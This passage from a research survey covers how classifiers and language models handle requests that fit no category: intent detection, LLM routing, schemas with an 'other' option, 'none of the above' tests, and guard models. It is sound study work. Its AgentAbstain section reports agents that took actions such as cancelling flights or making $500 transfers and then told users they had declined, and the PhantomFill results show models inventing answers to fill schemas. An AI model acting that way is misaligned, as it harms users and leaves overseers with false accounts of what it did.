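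They therefore built a harder test by withholding five of CLINC150's 15 banking intents that closely resemble some of the ten they kept. They trained five language models on those ten, with as few as five examples per intent, so the models learned "bill balance", for example, but not "bill due". RoBERTa, the best model overall, rejected 97.0% of CLINC150's original out-of-scope requests but only 78.4% of the withheld banking requests.

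The cause was the confidence scores. Scores for the original misfits were clearly lower than those for ordinary requests, but scores for the withheld banking requests overlapped with those for ordinary requests. As the geometry of softmax would suggest, high confidence did not mean that a request belonged to a known category. Training RoBERTa on the full training set made this worse by raising its confidence on the withheld requests.

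Zhang and colleagues tested whether shared vocabulary caused the confusion, since requests about a bill's due date and its balance both contain the word "bill". They hid the five words that each confusing pair of intents shared most often and ran the test again, but most of the confusion remained. In one request about a water bill, little more than "what day" and "my water" was still readable, and the model chose "bill balance" with a confidence of 0.84.

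In this experiment, RoBERTa's precision was 92.9% with distant misfits and 78.6% with near ones, mostly because the test had 1,000 distant misfits and only 350 near ones, against the same 500 ordinary requests. Based on the reported rates, RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 75 ordinary requests both times, so its precision with 1,000 near misfits would have been about 91%. Its recall differed more, as it missed 3% of the distant misfits and 22% of the near ones.

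Classifying requests and rejecting those that fit no intent are both harder when many intents are similar. Zhang and colleagues withheld 27 of Banking77's 77 intents at random and gave RoBERTa five examples of each remaining intent. It correctly classified only 43% of requests that belonged to these intents, and fewer than half of its rejections were correct. With ten examples per intent, it classified 60% correctly, and 56% of its rejections were correct.

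A financial regulator's taxonomy is more like Banking77 than the full CLINC150. Nearly everything the regulator receives concerns money, so most reports that fit no category will still be close to an existing one. An example is a complaint about rental debt on a form that lists other kinds of debt.

### Passing doubtful requests to a language model

A large language model can read an intent's description and judge whether a request matches it, but it is slow. In tests with a hospital's receptionist robot, *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* reports 0.065 seconds per request for BERT, which ran five times on each request, and 4.04 seconds for Llama-3 70B. Several teams therefore use a small classifier to handle clear requests and pass doubtful ones to a large language model.

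*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Telepathy Labs, a Zürich company whose classifier handles tens of thousands of customer interactions a day. The classifier, a compressed version of BERT, can choose only among the listed intents, which it ranks by probability. A second component measures how unfamiliar the request is. It rebuilds the request's vector as closely as it can from a set of reference vectors learned from the training requests, and the remaining error is the uncertainty score. If the score is below a threshold, the system uses the classifier's first choice.

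If the score is above the threshold, the request goes to Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model. Its prompt describes the classifier's three most probable intents and offers "out of scope" as a fourth option. This keeps the prompt short, but when the right intent is not in the top three, the language model must either choose a wrong one or reject a request that is in scope.

Zaera and colleagues trained a language model to reject out-of-scope requests without showing it any real ones. Each request appears twice in the training data. In an invented example, the request is "my parcel never came" and the correct intent is "missing delivery". The first copy comes with the classifier's top three intents, and the answer is "missing delivery". The second comes with three intents drawn at random from all the others, such as "opening hours", "discount codes" and "cancel subscription", and the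 answer is "out of scope". The researchers used only five requests per intent to build these pairs and shuffled the order of the options in every round of training.

Using three random intents is a clever way around the shortage of requests that fit no intent, but it may teach an easier skill than the system needs. Random intents usually have nothing to do with the request, whereas a real misfit comes with the three intents that the classifier scores as most similar to it.

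Even so, the training improved results when Zaera and colleagues tested it on 6,492 real requests from their own system, which people had sorted into 42 intents. When every request went to the language model, training raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70% and accuracy on ordinary requests from 77% to 86%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of the rejected requests did fit an intent.

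With the trained model, overall F1 on these requests stayed at about 0.85 however many the system escalated, so the company could send few requests to the language model with almost no loss in F1. With the untrained model, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.75 as more requests were escalated. On three public datasets from live chatbots, two for retailers and one for online gaming, the trained design averaged 0.76 at its best setting. The best earlier method, which also uses a small language model but runs it twice, averaged 0.75. On the dataset from a mattress retailer, however, training lowered accuracy on ordinary requests from 81% to 74%.

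The second stage can help only with the out-of-scope requests that reach it. On the three public datasets, the system escalated between 70% and 98% of them, depending on the dataset and the threshold. The rest stayed with the small classifier, which has no "out of scope" option and so assigned each one to an existing category.

*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* tested a similar design without training the language model. Five copies of BERT, each trained from a different random start, classify every request, and the system passes a request to the language model when their probabilities disagree. The prompt then lists just enough intents for their probabilities to add up to 85%. In preliminary tests, this short list contained the right intent slightly more than 90% of the time. The average time per request fell by more than 40%, from 4.04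 to 2.24 seconds with Llama-3 70B and from 1.93 to 1.10 seconds with Mixtral, but the system was still many times slower than BERT alone.

Its effect on misfits was mixed. On dialogue from television shows, BERT alone had an out-of-scope F1 of 49. Adding the language model DeepSeek-R1 70B with the shortened list reduced it to 29, and adding Llama-3 reduced it to 7. The scores fell because BERT alone treats every uncertain request as out of scope, while in the combined system the language model's answer can replace BERT's. A language model not trained on the task often picks a label anyway. But BERT alone got only 11% of ordinary requests right, against 42% for the combination with DeepSeek-R1. On the hospital robot's much smaller dataset, the same combination scored 45 on misfits, against 41 for BERT alone. People scored 63 on the television task, so it was hard even for them.

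A designer who adds a language model as a second stage should therefore check what happens to the misfits that the first stage already caught.

### Agents that must choose a tool

Language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks by calling software tools. A router decides which tool, queue or specialised model a request goes to, and the same problem arises when none of them fits.

Many routers have no option for requests that fit no category. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) compared ways to send a prompt to a model for mathematics, code or general text. Some methods train a classifier on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. Others skip this training and compare simple statistics of the activations with those of each category. Both were nearly perfect on easy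 distinctions, and the trained classifiers were better on fine ones. When a prompt mixed several intents, the simple statistics gave better estimates of uncertainty. Such estimates matter for reports that fit several categories, because a router can ask for clarification or escalate only if it detects the uncertainty. As described, though, the simple method always assigns the most similar category.

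*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes the second impossible, risky or unclear. The agent should do the first task, and refuse or ask a question in the second. In one pair, the user asks the agent to save the boarding pass for booking STN-48291. In the altered version, the booking number is missing and the inbox holds several boarding passes.

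An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both halves right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random, regardless of content, can expect at most 25%, since it must act on one task and hold back on the other. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, a program checks the log for the critical tool calls, a language model judges whether the agent's reply declines the request, and the two checks must agree. For tasks that only involve providing information, the score depends on the reply alone.

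Liu and colleagues tested 17 models that were available in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. The agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the workable tasks and held back correctly on 59.1% of the altered ones. Within each model, success on one half of a pair was associated with very slightly less success on the other. Newer models may well score higher, but this suggests that the improvement would not come automatically from greater skill at the tasks.

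Of the eight kinds of change, "insufficient tools" is the closest to an out-of-schema report. The request stays the same, but the environment lacks a tool needed to fulfill it. For example, a user might ask for a Slack message when the agent has only email tools. The table shows a selection of models. Its last column counts only the pairs in which the model did the workable task correctly, to separate restraint from general ability.

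| Model | Paired accuracy, insufficient tools | Held back, if it could do the workable task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 47.5% |

This was the easiest category, with an average of 67%. Requests with a missing detail averaged 51%, and cases with two conflicting sources of evidence averaged 28%. The category has only 34 pairs and each model did each task once, so one task moves a score by about three points. The differences at the top of the table mean little, but the gap between 97% and 38% is real.

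A missing tool is probably easier to notice than a missing category because the agent can read the tool list and see that nothing on it does the job. The benchmark's pipeline also accepted a task only if no other tool could substitute for the missing one, so its tasks are more like reports that are far from every category than reports that nearly fit one. An intake system's taxonomy usually has a category that almost fits, and it is harder to judge whether that category is close enough.

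Earlier tests found worse results. According to the review by Liu and colleagues, leading models in ToolBeHonest (2024) scored only 37% to 45% on recognising tasks that they could not solve with a fixed set of tools. Noisy-ToolBench, which removes details from users' requests, found that agents made up the missing values when they should have asked for them.

### Acting first and admitting it afterwards

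An agent can also notice the problem too late. Liu and colleagues sorted the runs on altered tasks by what the agent did and what it told the user:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and explained why | 59.9% |
| Took no harmful action but never declined or raised the problem | 17.8% |
| Went ahead as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Acted, then told the user that it had declined | 2.6% |

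The last group has only 115 runs, but they leave a false record. In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book another under contradictory conditions. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, leaving the user with no reservation. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. On the altered tasks that involved a real change, these two models acted first and declined afterwards in about 10% and 9% of runs, respectively.

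Better detection would not have prevented many of the other failures. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool's output.

The equivalent at an intake desk would be an agent that closes a complaint or sends it to the wrong office, and then notes that the complaint did not really fit. A search of the notes for doubtful cases would find it, but too late for the person who complained. The silent cases in the second row may be worse for an office, because nothing has been done with the report and no clerk is alerted to look at it.

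One remedy is to check an action before it takes effect. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *No Action Without a NOD*, tested this on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. One model keeps a written record of what the customer wants and what is still missing, and another talks to the customer and proposes actions. Before any action that changes an order or a booking, a stronger model, GPT-5.1, approves it, sends it back for revision or blocks it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues compared this design with the same small models working alone, and with a version in which the models abstain when unsure. The figures below are averages over the six models they tested.

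| Design | Shop: tasks completed | Shop: critical actions that were correct | Airline: tasks completed | Airline: critical actions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 41% | 79% | 34% | 81% |
| One model that abstains when unsure | 29% | 85% | 37% | 88% |
| Separate record and stronger checker | 55% | 88% | 44% | 92% |

Abstaining made the agents' actions more accurate in both settings, but in the shop it also reduced the number of tasks they finished by more than a quarter. GPT-OSS-20B's completion rate fell from 38% to 14%. The checker did better than abstaining on both accuracy and task completion, mainly because it could return a proposal for correction. A version that could revise but not block completed about as many tasks as the full design. This suggests that escalation in an intake system works better when the reviewer can repair the decision, though the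 reviewer here was also a much stronger model than the one it checked.

### Who writes the misfits, and how many there are

Researchers decide how many out-of-scope items a test contains and what those items are like, so the tests cannot show how often a real office receives one. The shares below come from the test sets, except the 2% at the invented complaints desk.

| Test | Share of items that fit nothing | Where the misfits come from |
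|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 18% | Crowd workers' mistakes and answers to prompts |
| Banking77, with 25% of intents known | About 75% | Intents that researchers withheld |
| PowerPlay11, from online gaming | About 68% | Messages to a live chatbot |
| AgentAbstain | 50% | Workable tasks that a language model altered |
| Invented complaints desk | 2% | Not applicable |

Someone has already named a withheld intent, collected dozens of examples of it and decided where it ends. The first reports of a new problem come without any of this preparation, and they may be vague or mixed up with an old problem. AgentAbstain's tasks are also clearly defined, because each contains exactly one flaw. Human raters judged at least 92% of the tasks they sampled to be well designed, but that figure does not measure how often such flaws occur in real work.

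Misfits from live chatbots are the most realistic, and results on them suggest that misfits written for datasets are too easy. Zaera and colleagues reached 70% recall with 51% precision on their company's requests, while RoBERTa reached 97% recall with 93% precision on CLINC150's misfits in the banking test. The methods and numbers of intents also differ, so the misfits can explain only part of the gap.

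The high shares of misfits in these tests also raise a detector's precision. In the banking test with near misses, RoBERTa caught 78% of the misfits and wrongly rejected about 15% of ordinary requests, and 79% of its rejections were correct. At the complaints desk, with 20 misfits among 1,000 reports, a detector with the same rates would catch about 16 misfits and wrongly reject about 147 ordinary complaints, so only about one rejection in ten would be correct.

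## Experiments on language models given a fixed list

An operator can adjust the thresholds in those intent classifiers, but a language model given its categories in a prompt has no such threshold. It writes its answer as text, and whether it can answer "none of these" depends on the instructions and the output format the operator requires.

### How software holds a model to the list

Operators usually want an answer that other software can read, so they restrict the model's output. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words), and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software that restricts output, known as guided or constrained decoding, turns the permitted answers into a graph of allowed next steps. *Data-Balanced Curriculum Learning for Audio Question Answering* (2025) describes how a mask then sets the probability of every disallowed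 token to zero and the model picks from the rest.

Suppose a shop's help desk allows only the labels "billing", "technical", "account" and "shipping", and a customer asks whether the shop's suppliers use child labour. Without restrictions, the model might give 60% to "ethics", 25% to "none", 9% to "account", 3% to "shipping", 2% to "billing" and 1% to "technical". The mask removes the first two and rescales the remaining 15% to total 100%, so "account" rises from 9% to 60%. The question is recorded as "account", and the record doesn't show that 85% of the probability was outside the list.

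A schema is a machine-readable description of the output that the software will accept. This one produces the error above, because the model must fill the field and only four values are legal:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "issue_type": { "enum": ["billing", "technical", "account", "shipping"] }
  },
  "required": ["issue_type"]
}
```

The next schema follows the pattern that dottxt recommends for sorting support tickets. The model must return either a known label alone, or "other" with a description of at most 80 characters:

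```json
{
  "oneOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "issue_type": { "enum": ["billing", "technical", "account", "shipping"] }
      },
      "required": ["issue_type"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "issue_type": { "const": "other" },
        "other_issue_type": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 80 }
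      },
      "required": ["issue_type", "other_issue_type"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

Tickets with a known label look almost the same as before, so routing rules and dashboards keep working. The child labour question can now be labelled "other" with a description such as "supplier ethics", which a person can read and count.

Restricting a model's output guarantees only the form of the answer. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) separates structural failures, such as a missing field, from semantic ones, such as a wrong value, which masking tokens cannot prevent. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), a model that gets stuck while working from a prompt alone can skip a field or write a null value, but an enforced schema prevents both.

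### Whether models take the way out

An escape option helps only if the model uses it. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models questions that nobody could answer from the input. One question was how people had reacted to a social media post, and the input gave the number of likes (12,400) and replies (870) but not the text of any reply. Each model answered in prose, then through a schema that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a null value in every field, and then through a schema with required fields and no escape option. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

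| Model | Prose | Schema with an escape | Schema without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (usually broke the format) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (always broke the format) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The format alone accounted for the difference in GPT-5.5's results. Haiku avoided inventing anything under the strict schema only because it wrote a prose explanation where the program expected data, which would look like a crash in a working system. The nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials even when the escape option was available.

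The schema in this test was part of the prompt, so a model could ignore it. Usman then enforced it on five of the open models. In about 200 trials, these models never used the escape on the three fields that described the reaction. They used it 12 times on a fourth field, which asked how controversial the post was, after inventing answers for the other three. An instruction not to infer sentiment cut inventions from 39% to 4% in prose, but under the strict schema it made no difference for four of the six models that Usman tested.

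Usman's second set of inputs is closer to what an intake desk receives: support tickets with details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, plus a note that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 filled in the required customer sentiment in all 20 trials, for example "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. In the field for a representative quote, it wrote that none was available. An enumerated field, unlike a free-text one, has no room for that kind of caveat. When the transcript was present, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly.

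These inputs lack information, whereas an out-of-schema report may be full of detail, so the experiment is better evidence about reports that are too thin to sort than about reports that need a new category. Still, it suggests that adding "other" to a schema does not guarantee that a model will use it when it should, especially if the model is a small one that an office might choose to save money. Similarly, Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, found that open-weight models padded their lists when a schema required a minimum number of entries, such as three customer requests from one document. Allowing "N/A" while still enforcing the minimum reduced padding only from 90.1% to 51.0%.

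### Taking the right answer off the list

A more direct test removes the correct category and checks whether the model still picks one of the others. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) did this with a benchmark called Know-No. It includes 1,000 customer queries from Banking77, with all 77 intents as options, and 1,000 questions about stories for primary school children, with four options each. The paper tested three prompts. One added "none-of-them" to the options, one told the model in the instructions that it could answer "none-of-them", and one gave no hint.

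The table shows the share of right answers. After the correct option was removed, the model was right if it rejected the list or, in the version without a hint, gave the missing answer. The model is GPT-4o from May 2024, which the paper calls GPT-4.

| Condition | Banking queries, GPT-4o | Reading questions, GPT-4o | Reading questions, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer on the list | 69% | 99% | 100% |
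| Removed, "none-of-them" among the options | 2% | 80% | 96% |
| Removed, "none-of-them" in the instructions | 6% | 80% | 97% |
| Removed, no hint | 2% | 41% | 93% |

The gap between the model and people on the reading questions is convincing, although each human figure comes from only 100 answers from four participants. The correct answer was in the story, so a reader could easily see that it was missing from the list.

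The banking result is more dramatic and harder to interpret. Banking77 contains many similar intents. For example, the query "An unauthorized payment is in my app" is labelled with the intent for card payments that the customer does not recognise. When that label is removed, the list still has an intent for unrecognised direct debits, which a person might reasonably choose. The researchers gave no human baseline for the banking queries, so we don't know how often people would have answered "none". GPT-4o had also chosen a different label from the official one for 31% of the queries when all 77 were available, and for those queries, deleting the official label usually left GPT-4o's own choice on the list. On the other 69%, it still rejected the list less than a tenth of the time.

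Without a hint, models sometimes gave the missing answer under a letter that belonged to another option. In one example, the right answer, Rick, was not listed, and option C was Stephanie. One type of reply was "C. Rick". A person would understand this, but a program that reads only the letter would record Stephanie.

Based on such results, *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) hypothesizes that models answer multiple-choice questions by choosing the least wrong option. If so, a model's high score when the right answer is listed is weak evidence of how it will respond when that answer is missing.

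### Reliable solvers that still pick something

Newer models do much better on clean questions. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each, removed the right option, and let the model pick one of the other nine or abstain. Under the prompt's scoring rule, a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0. The prompt also told the model to abstain if no option was correct, so abstaining was always the best choice. They also tested two models on 340 four-option questions from mixed subjects.

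| Model and subject | Right, with the answer listed | Abstained, with the answer removed | Picked a wrong option on questions it reliably solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mathematics | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, mathematics | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, mathematics | 97.5% | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, mixed subjects | 94.0% | 53.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, mathematics | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

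A model may pick a wrong option because it never knew the right answer and so cannot tell that it is missing. To exclude these cases from the last column, Kim and Jung asked each original question three times and kept only those that the model got right every time. On the mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option in 46.5% of all cases and in 42.2% of the cases it had reliably solved. Ignorance therefore explains little of the problem, since the model often failed to reject the three wrong options even on questions it had answered correctly when the right option was listed.

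The size of the stated penalty for a wrong answer made little difference in Kim and Jung's experiment. With penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the mathematics questions that it reliably solved. A model that takes its chance of being right into account should need more confidence to answer as the penalty rises. If an answer has probability p of being right and the penalty is k, its expected score is 4p − k(1 − p), which is above zero when p is greater than k/(4 + k). The three penalties therefore put the threshold for answering at 11%, 20% and 33%. These are far below the 90% threshold at the complaints desk, so the experiment does not show whether a much more severe penalty would help.

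Telling the models that the list might not contain a correct option helped much more than telling them to abstain if unsure. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 23.5% of the time when the prompt only stated the scoring rule and allowed abstention, 21.5% when it was told to abstain if unsure, and 12.8% when it was told to abstain if none of the choices was correct. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the three figures were 31.2%, 32.5% and 9.1%. This fits the theory that ambiguity and novelty are separate problems, since a model can be sure which option is closest even when none is right.

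An operator can easily add such a sentence to a prompt, but it might also lead a model to reject valid answers. Kim and Jung did not measure this, because they did not offer the option to abstain when the right answer was present. A model that abstained every time would have scored 100% on the altered questions. Know-No offers some evidence on this side effect. It replaced one wrong option with "none-of-them" and kept the right one. GPT-4o's accuracy on a sample of reading questions was almost unchanged at 99.6%, while Llama 3 8B's accuracy on much harder questions about equations in scientific papers fell from 30% to 15%. An escape option probably reduces accuracy only a little when the model is good at the task and more when it is not.

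### When the other options are close

Some recent systems, called decision models, take a question and a list of choices and return a probability for each choice instead of text. The probabilities add up to one. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three of these models, Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists with no correct choice. When "none of the above" was added to a list, it was always the correct answer.

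| Choices on the list | "None of the above" chosen |
|---|---|
| Random tools or passages unrelated to the question | 93–100% |
| Passages on related topics that do not answer the question | 79–88% |
| Ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, none of them violated | 7–37% |

Of the three, the legal cases are the most like sorting a complaint into a taxonomy. The model reads the facts of a case and decides which of the listed articles a state violated, and the right answer is none of them. People do bring complaints under every article on the list, and the facts describe a real grievance. Jev answered "none of the above" in 37% of these cases, GPT-6 Luna Decisions in 17% and Liquid d1 in 7%.

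Without that option, the models' average confidence in the article they chose was between 0.83 and 0.87. On cases with exactly one violated article, their confidence had been accurate to within 1 to 3 percentage points on average. Good calibration on reports that fit a category therefore did not prevent high confidence on reports that fit none, much as with the rent complaint that a softmax classifier filed under credit cards. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer for about 46% of the lists of random choices. It gave no reason, so the person who receives the case would not know what was wrong with it.

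Forced labels can also concentrate in one category. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examined tools that guess a voter's race from a name using four categories. Every available label was wrong for 2,000 of the voters, who had described themselves as something else, such as American Indian or multiracial. Of the labels that two of the tools based on census data gave this group, about 70% were "White". Language models left many of these voters unlabelled, with Claude Haiku leaving 65% unlabelled. A statistician using the census tools would see a larger White majority and no sign that a category was missing.

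### People and "none of the above"

Exam designers argued about offering "None of the above" as an option long before language models existed. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares their findings with results from 28 models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Scores typically fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" replaced the right answer. Strong models of the time also did worse, with DeepSeek-V3 falling from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, scores stayed close to normal.

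Students also do worse when "none of the above" is correct. In an earlier exam study that Tam and colleagues cite, they averaged 42% on those questions and 61% on ordinary ones. People hardly made mistakes in Know-No, probably because they had the answer in front of them in a simple story, while the exam students were often unsure of it. The comparison between students and models is indirect because they answered different questions.

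The models lost the least accuracy in mathematics and the most in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a mathematical answer can be worked out first and then compared with the list, while an ethical question requires weighing the options against each other. Sorting complaints mostly requires this kind of weighing. The mixed-subject results from Kim and Jung point the same way, although that test also differed in the number of options.

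Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of good and bad responses to questions with and without a valid answer. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "None of the above" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where another option was correct, because the model now chose "None of the above" too often.

### When "other" takes too much

Some models do this without special training. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots and human annotators identical instructions to sort the same 500 Bengali social media comments into seven topics or "Other". The table shows how many comments each put under "Other" and under two of the topics.

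| Sorted by | Other | National | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 291 | 96 | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 427 | 47 | 2 |
| Gemini | 390 | 51 | 4 |
| Grok | 441 | 27 | 2 |
| Claude | 169 | 191 | 25 |

Of the 209 comments that people gave a topic, ChatGPT must have put at least 136 under "Other". These are false rejections, and in an office they would fill the miscellaneous queue with reports that belong in an existing category. Claude made the opposite error. Of the 291 comments that people put under "Other", it must have given a topic to at least 122, probably often "National".

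The instructions told both people and chatbots to choose "Other" when the category was unclear, and Pramanik and colleagues attribute the excess use of "Other" to this rule. That is plausible, but they did not test the chatbots without it, and people following the same rule chose "Other" far less often than three of the chatbots did. Whatever the cause, the share of reports labeled "Other" is a poor measure of how many fit no category, because it ranged from 34% to 88% across chatbots given the same reports.

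Better-worded rules can make a model less likely both to force reports into specific categories and to overuse "Other". *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) studies a set of written rules (a codebook) for sorting news reports of political violence in Pakistan into eleven specific event types and "Other". Using the original rules, Llama 3.3 70B put only 42% of the true "Other" reports in that category and filed 30% under assassination. It also put some riots in "Other".

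Tai and Li found two faults in the codebook. It defined "Other" mainly as whatever does not fit elsewhere, which gives a model little to look for. Its entry for assassination included any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killer had chosen the victim. They rewrote "Other" to apply when the report has too little information about attacker and target, or when the event falls outside every specific type. They also limited assassination to cases where the report shows deliberate targeting. On 1,045 new reports, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. The score for riots also improved, although they had not changed that entry.

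An intake office might want to split the new rule in two, because it covers both reports with too little information and reports that need a new category. As in medical coding, nobody can separate the two kinds afterwards if they share a label.

In a second codebook, about how politicians claim credit for European Union decisions, the model put too many statements in the fallback category. Of 70 statements it filed there, 29 belonged elsewhere. Tai and Li traced this to conflicting rules about statements with "must" or "should". Rewriting those rules improved the scores for the three specific categories and slightly lowered the fallback score. The first set of changes also helped a different model, Gemma, but the second did not reproduce its gains there, so an operator who changes models should test the rules again. Tai and Li note that higher scores show only that the model agrees better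 with existing labels, which may themselves be wrong.

Many taxonomies do not have their rules for applying labels in writing. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the methods of published papers with Jev, which saw only the names of the labels. Jev did worse than the original method on 34 test sets. The most common cause, on 18 of them, was a convention that the annotators followed but the label's name did not state. A complaints office probably has many such conventions, which new clerks learn from colleagues but a model would have to get from its prompt.

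### Invented labels and too many labels

If the software does not enforce the list, a model can write a label that is not on it. In *Order from Chaos*, Kamen (2025) had ten models sort 8,660 texts into the 690 general categories that online advertisers use. The prompt forbade categories outside the list and told the model to answer "None" if nothing fit. Depending on the model, 0.7% to 5.9% of the labels were still not on the list. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate and gave about 10.5 labels per text, so it invented roughly six labels for every ten texts.

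Models invent labels less often when they have been trained on the list. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) tested models trained to assign customer-service topics. The largest model invented labels for 100 of 39,172 texts (0.26%), using 29 different labels. Most were plausible, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue".

A program cannot route a report to a label that does not exist, so operators have reason to suppress labels that a model invents. Masking prevents the model from writing them. They can also be converted afterwards, as when *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) sorted documents by subject and changed every label outside its list of seven to "other". Both methods lose possible suggestions for new categories, such as when a model writes "rental-debt" on 40 complaints in a week. An operator who converts labels can save the original text first and count these suggestions,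 but someone still has to read them because many will be variants of existing labels, like "shipping-issue".

Over-assignment was the larger problem in Kamen's test. Human experts gave each text 4.01 categories on average, while the models gave between about 5 and 10.5. On average, at most 47% of a model's labels matched the experts'. Llama 3.3 70B found 87% of the right categories, but only 40% of the labels it gave were right. An intake system that copied each report to every queue matching its labels would send most of the copies to the wrong people, and a report that fit no category could reach several wrong teams with no one responsible for it.

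Decision models tend to favor one correct choice even when the list contains several. On lists with two or more correct choices, Munot found that the average gap between the most and least probable correct choice was 55 to 74 percentage points. Even when the list contained five identical copies of one correct choice, the gap was 17 to 79 points. An intake system could therefore treat a report about both a wrong charge and a rude employee as clearly about one problem, and never send it to the office that handles the other.

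### From exam questions to messy reports

An exam question usually has one right answer, so removing it should leave only wrong options. Even so, Kim and Jung had to discard 119 of 1,237 mathematics questions and 60 of 400 mixed ones because the official answer was mistaken or another option was arguably right. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and the list still included 15:60 after 1:4 was removed. Tam and colleagues excluded questions with similar problems, such as one where "embryo" remained after "fetus" was removed. Categories in a complaints taxonomy overlap far more, and an intake system can't discard complaints that are hard to classify.

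Real reports are also longer and less complete. A single message may describe three problems and leave out the fact needed to categorize it, and the reporter may be wrong about what happened, so models probably do better on the exam tests than they would at an intake desk. Models may also score higher on questions they saw in training, an advantage they would not have with a problem that has just appeared. The Know-No paper suggests that Llama 3 may have seen Banking77 in training, because the model wrote labels with the original dataset's underscores even after these had been changed to hyphens.

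In other ways the tests may be too harsh. Some choices scored as failures would do little damage, because staff on a neighbouring queue may be able to deal with the report or pass it on. Operators can also improve on a bare list by describing each category, allowing "other" with a description, and telling the model that the list may be incomplete. Few of the experiments do all three.

An office can run this kind of test on its own reports by taking one category, such as rental debt, off the list. It can then run a few hundred old rental complaints through the same model, prompt and schema and see how they are classified. It should mix in ordinary complaints that fit the remaining categories, at a realistic ratio, because only these can reveal false rejections. Like the classifier tests with withheld intents, this test shows only how the system handles a missing category that the office already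 understands.

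## Experiments on harm classifiers and on finding new categories

Researchers also run the withheld-category test on harm classifiers. A harm classifier, or guard model, judges whether text or images are harmful and usually which category of harm they fall under. AI companies use these models to screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers.

A classifier can mishandle a report of an unlisted harm in two ways. If it judges the report harmless, nobody sees it. If it judges the report harmful but files it under the nearest category, someone may see it, though perhaps the wrong team with the wrong instructions. A model can be good at spotting harm and still poor at noticing that none of its categories fit, so the two abilities need separate tests.

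### Whether an unlisted harm still looks harmful

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built a small guard model that marks a prompt as safe or unsafe and highlights the words behind its decision. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts sorted by kind of harm, and another on the same collection without four randomly chosen topics. They then tested both versions on prompts about those four topics. The table gives each version's F1 scores for the safe-or-unsafe decision.

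| Topic | Topic included in training | Topic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

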